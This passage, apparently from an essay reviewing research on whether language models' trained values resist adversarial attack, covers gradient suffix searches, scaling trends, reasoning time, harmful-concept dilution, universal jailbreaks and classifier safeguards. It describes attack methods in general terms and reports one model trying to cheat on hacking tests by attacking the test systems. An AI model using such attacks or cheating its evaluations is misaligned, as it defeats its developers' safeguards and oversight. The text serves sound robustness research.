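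The safeguard compensates for shallow training without making it deeper. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Some models drifted away from it without an attacker, in long conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. A model's position on the axis is also a crude measure of its values. Qwen moved about as far from the Assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it was more willing to answer harmful questions as the demon. An attacker who could compute gradients might therefore look for inputs that produce harmful output while keeping the model's position on the axis normal.

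Nobody appears to have published that test, or any test of a trained character against inputs optimised with access to the weights. The attacks on character so far consist of fixed instructions, supplied text and handwritten personas. Such attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate rose from 12.2% to 94% when the attacker could learn. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Maiya and colleagues released their models. Researchers could run the same suffix search on a model before and after character training, and on a third version trained only to refuse. If character training protects a model's values, the search should take longest against the character-trained version.

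One small sign so far suggests that improving a model's character does not always make it more resistant to attack. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic found that the model followed its constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants, better than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also resisted misuse better overall, but it was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to having the opening of its reply written for it.

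### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Values might also become more robust as models grow, without anyone training for depth. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because a successful attack on a classifier is clearly defined. The strongest attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to each text.

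Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5%.

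The resistance the models gained from this training depended partly on where the attack appeared. After training on strings added at the end of a text, larger models also resisted strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved less. But no model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning. As with the defended Go programs, a change that would hardly matter to a person was enough to get around the defence.

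Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more. They held the attack's success rate at 2% and compared the computation A for an attack with the computation D for adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

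Larger models also helped the defender, because attacking them took more resources at every level of defence. If this trend continued, attacks would eventually take more resources than the training that resists them. This prediction is extrapolated from classifiers and assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient method.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares attacks on language models by the total computation each one needs. Larger models took much more computation to attack with gradients but barely more to attack with ready-made templates. An attacker can also reduce the computation needed to attack a large model by optimising a prompt on a small one and transferring it. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm. An average therefore doesn't show how little computation the easiest attack needs, and that is the attack an attacker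 will choose.

### Time to think

Giving a model more time to reason before it answers can also make its trained dispositions harder to overturn. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. In many cases the attack's success rate fell towards zero, although the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks. They also found important exceptions and described new attacks on the reasoning itself.

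*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, as long as the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning is visible, more of it makes the model less robust, because each extra sentence is another chance to write something harmful, whatever the final answer says, as Millière saw with DeepSeek R1. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly. Wu and Xiang point out that attackers may be able to extract it, and that a model that uses tools as it reasons can do harm before it answers.

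More reasoning doesn't have to mean more reasoning about safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, proved a theorem about how much of the latter a model needs. They represent a prompt as an average of unrelated concepts, only one of which, c₀, is harmful:

$$x_0=\frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k)$$

The other k concepts are wrapping, such as a story, a coding exercise or a fictional setting. While reasoning, the model names concepts and judges whether they are safe. According to the theorem, the number of these judgements must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse.

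The reason is that harmless concepts dilute the harmful one. Suppose that a prompt contains one harmful concept and k harmless ones, that each correct judgement pushes the model towards refusing by the harmful concept's share of the prompt, 1/(k + 1), and that the model refuses once the total reaches 0.5. With three harmless concepts it needs two correct judgements, and with 99 it needs 50. An attacker can therefore raise the number needed by adding harmless material, but that number grows only linearly, far more slowly than the number of possible prompts.

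The theorem is encouraging only if its assumptions hold, namely that the model contains a perfect detector of harmful concepts and that harmless wrapping never triggers it. An optimised input may attack the detector or make the judgements wrong, and then more judgements of the same kind won't help. The theorem also gives only a minimum amount of safety reasoning, so a model could do that much and still comply.

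Wei and colleagues checked the idea on Qwen-3-1.7B with jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity of prompt | Tokens of reasoning | Share about safety when the model refused | Share about safety when the attack worked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model reasoned for longer about complex prompts, but a smaller share of its reasoning concerned safety, and attacks succeeded more often. The comparison between refusals and failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is going to refuse will naturally write more about why. The researchers got better evidence by rewarding a DeepSeek model for matching its safety reasoning to the complexity of the prompt, which cut the success rate of a collection of jailbreaks from 68.7% to 5.6%.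 However, these were existing prompts, not ones optimised against the new training.

### Values and filters in deployed models

When a company says its model has become safer, it may mean the model itself, the filters around it or both. This distinction is essential when assessing values, because a filter can block a harmful reply without changing the model's disposition to produce it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes trained refusals from external safeguards more clearly than most sources. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra with trained refusals, classifiers that watch for misuse, and later checks on accounts. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, so the model's own conduct appears to have changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the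 improvement extends to longer tasks, and lists monitoring of Astra's actions as an additional safeguard.

At the 91.5% refusal rate on the test collection, five independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 36% of the time. The collection also doesn't measure what a search with access to Astra's weights would find.

In another evaluation, OpenAI switched off the cyber safeguards and gave the models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement in Astra's dispositions, but nobody was optimising inputs to make it cheat, so the result applies only to average-case behaviour.

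Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers, as the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains. In the system card for the pair, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable and acknowledges that the classifiers also block some harmless work. Mythos had mixed results on the standard safety tests compared with its predecessor. The strongest claim of resistance therefore applies to the model and its classifiers together, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave without them.

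Developers also use filters in emergencies. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). This is a sensible way to stop a known attack quickly, but in Carlini's terms, it blocks the exploit and may leave the vulnerability in place.

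Outside testers see the combined effect. The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that in 2026 the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. These results predate Astra and Fable 5.1.

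The improvement is also very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A general unwillingness to hurt people would probably protect more uniformly, even if it were strongest where the stakes are highest. Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, including separate classifiers as well as extra training, rather than to the models' greater ability.

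An attack that takes an expert five hours is harder but still possible, and a universal jailbreak spreads that work over many uses. If people send 10,000 harmful requests with it before the developer reacts, each request has taken less than two seconds of the expert's time. The five hours do give the developer time to notice the failed attempts and close the account. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can avoid these defences, because no company monitors the account and the attacker can leave out the classifiers. Only the values in the weights can still offer protection then, and the attacker can optimise inputs against them for as long as the computing budget lasts.
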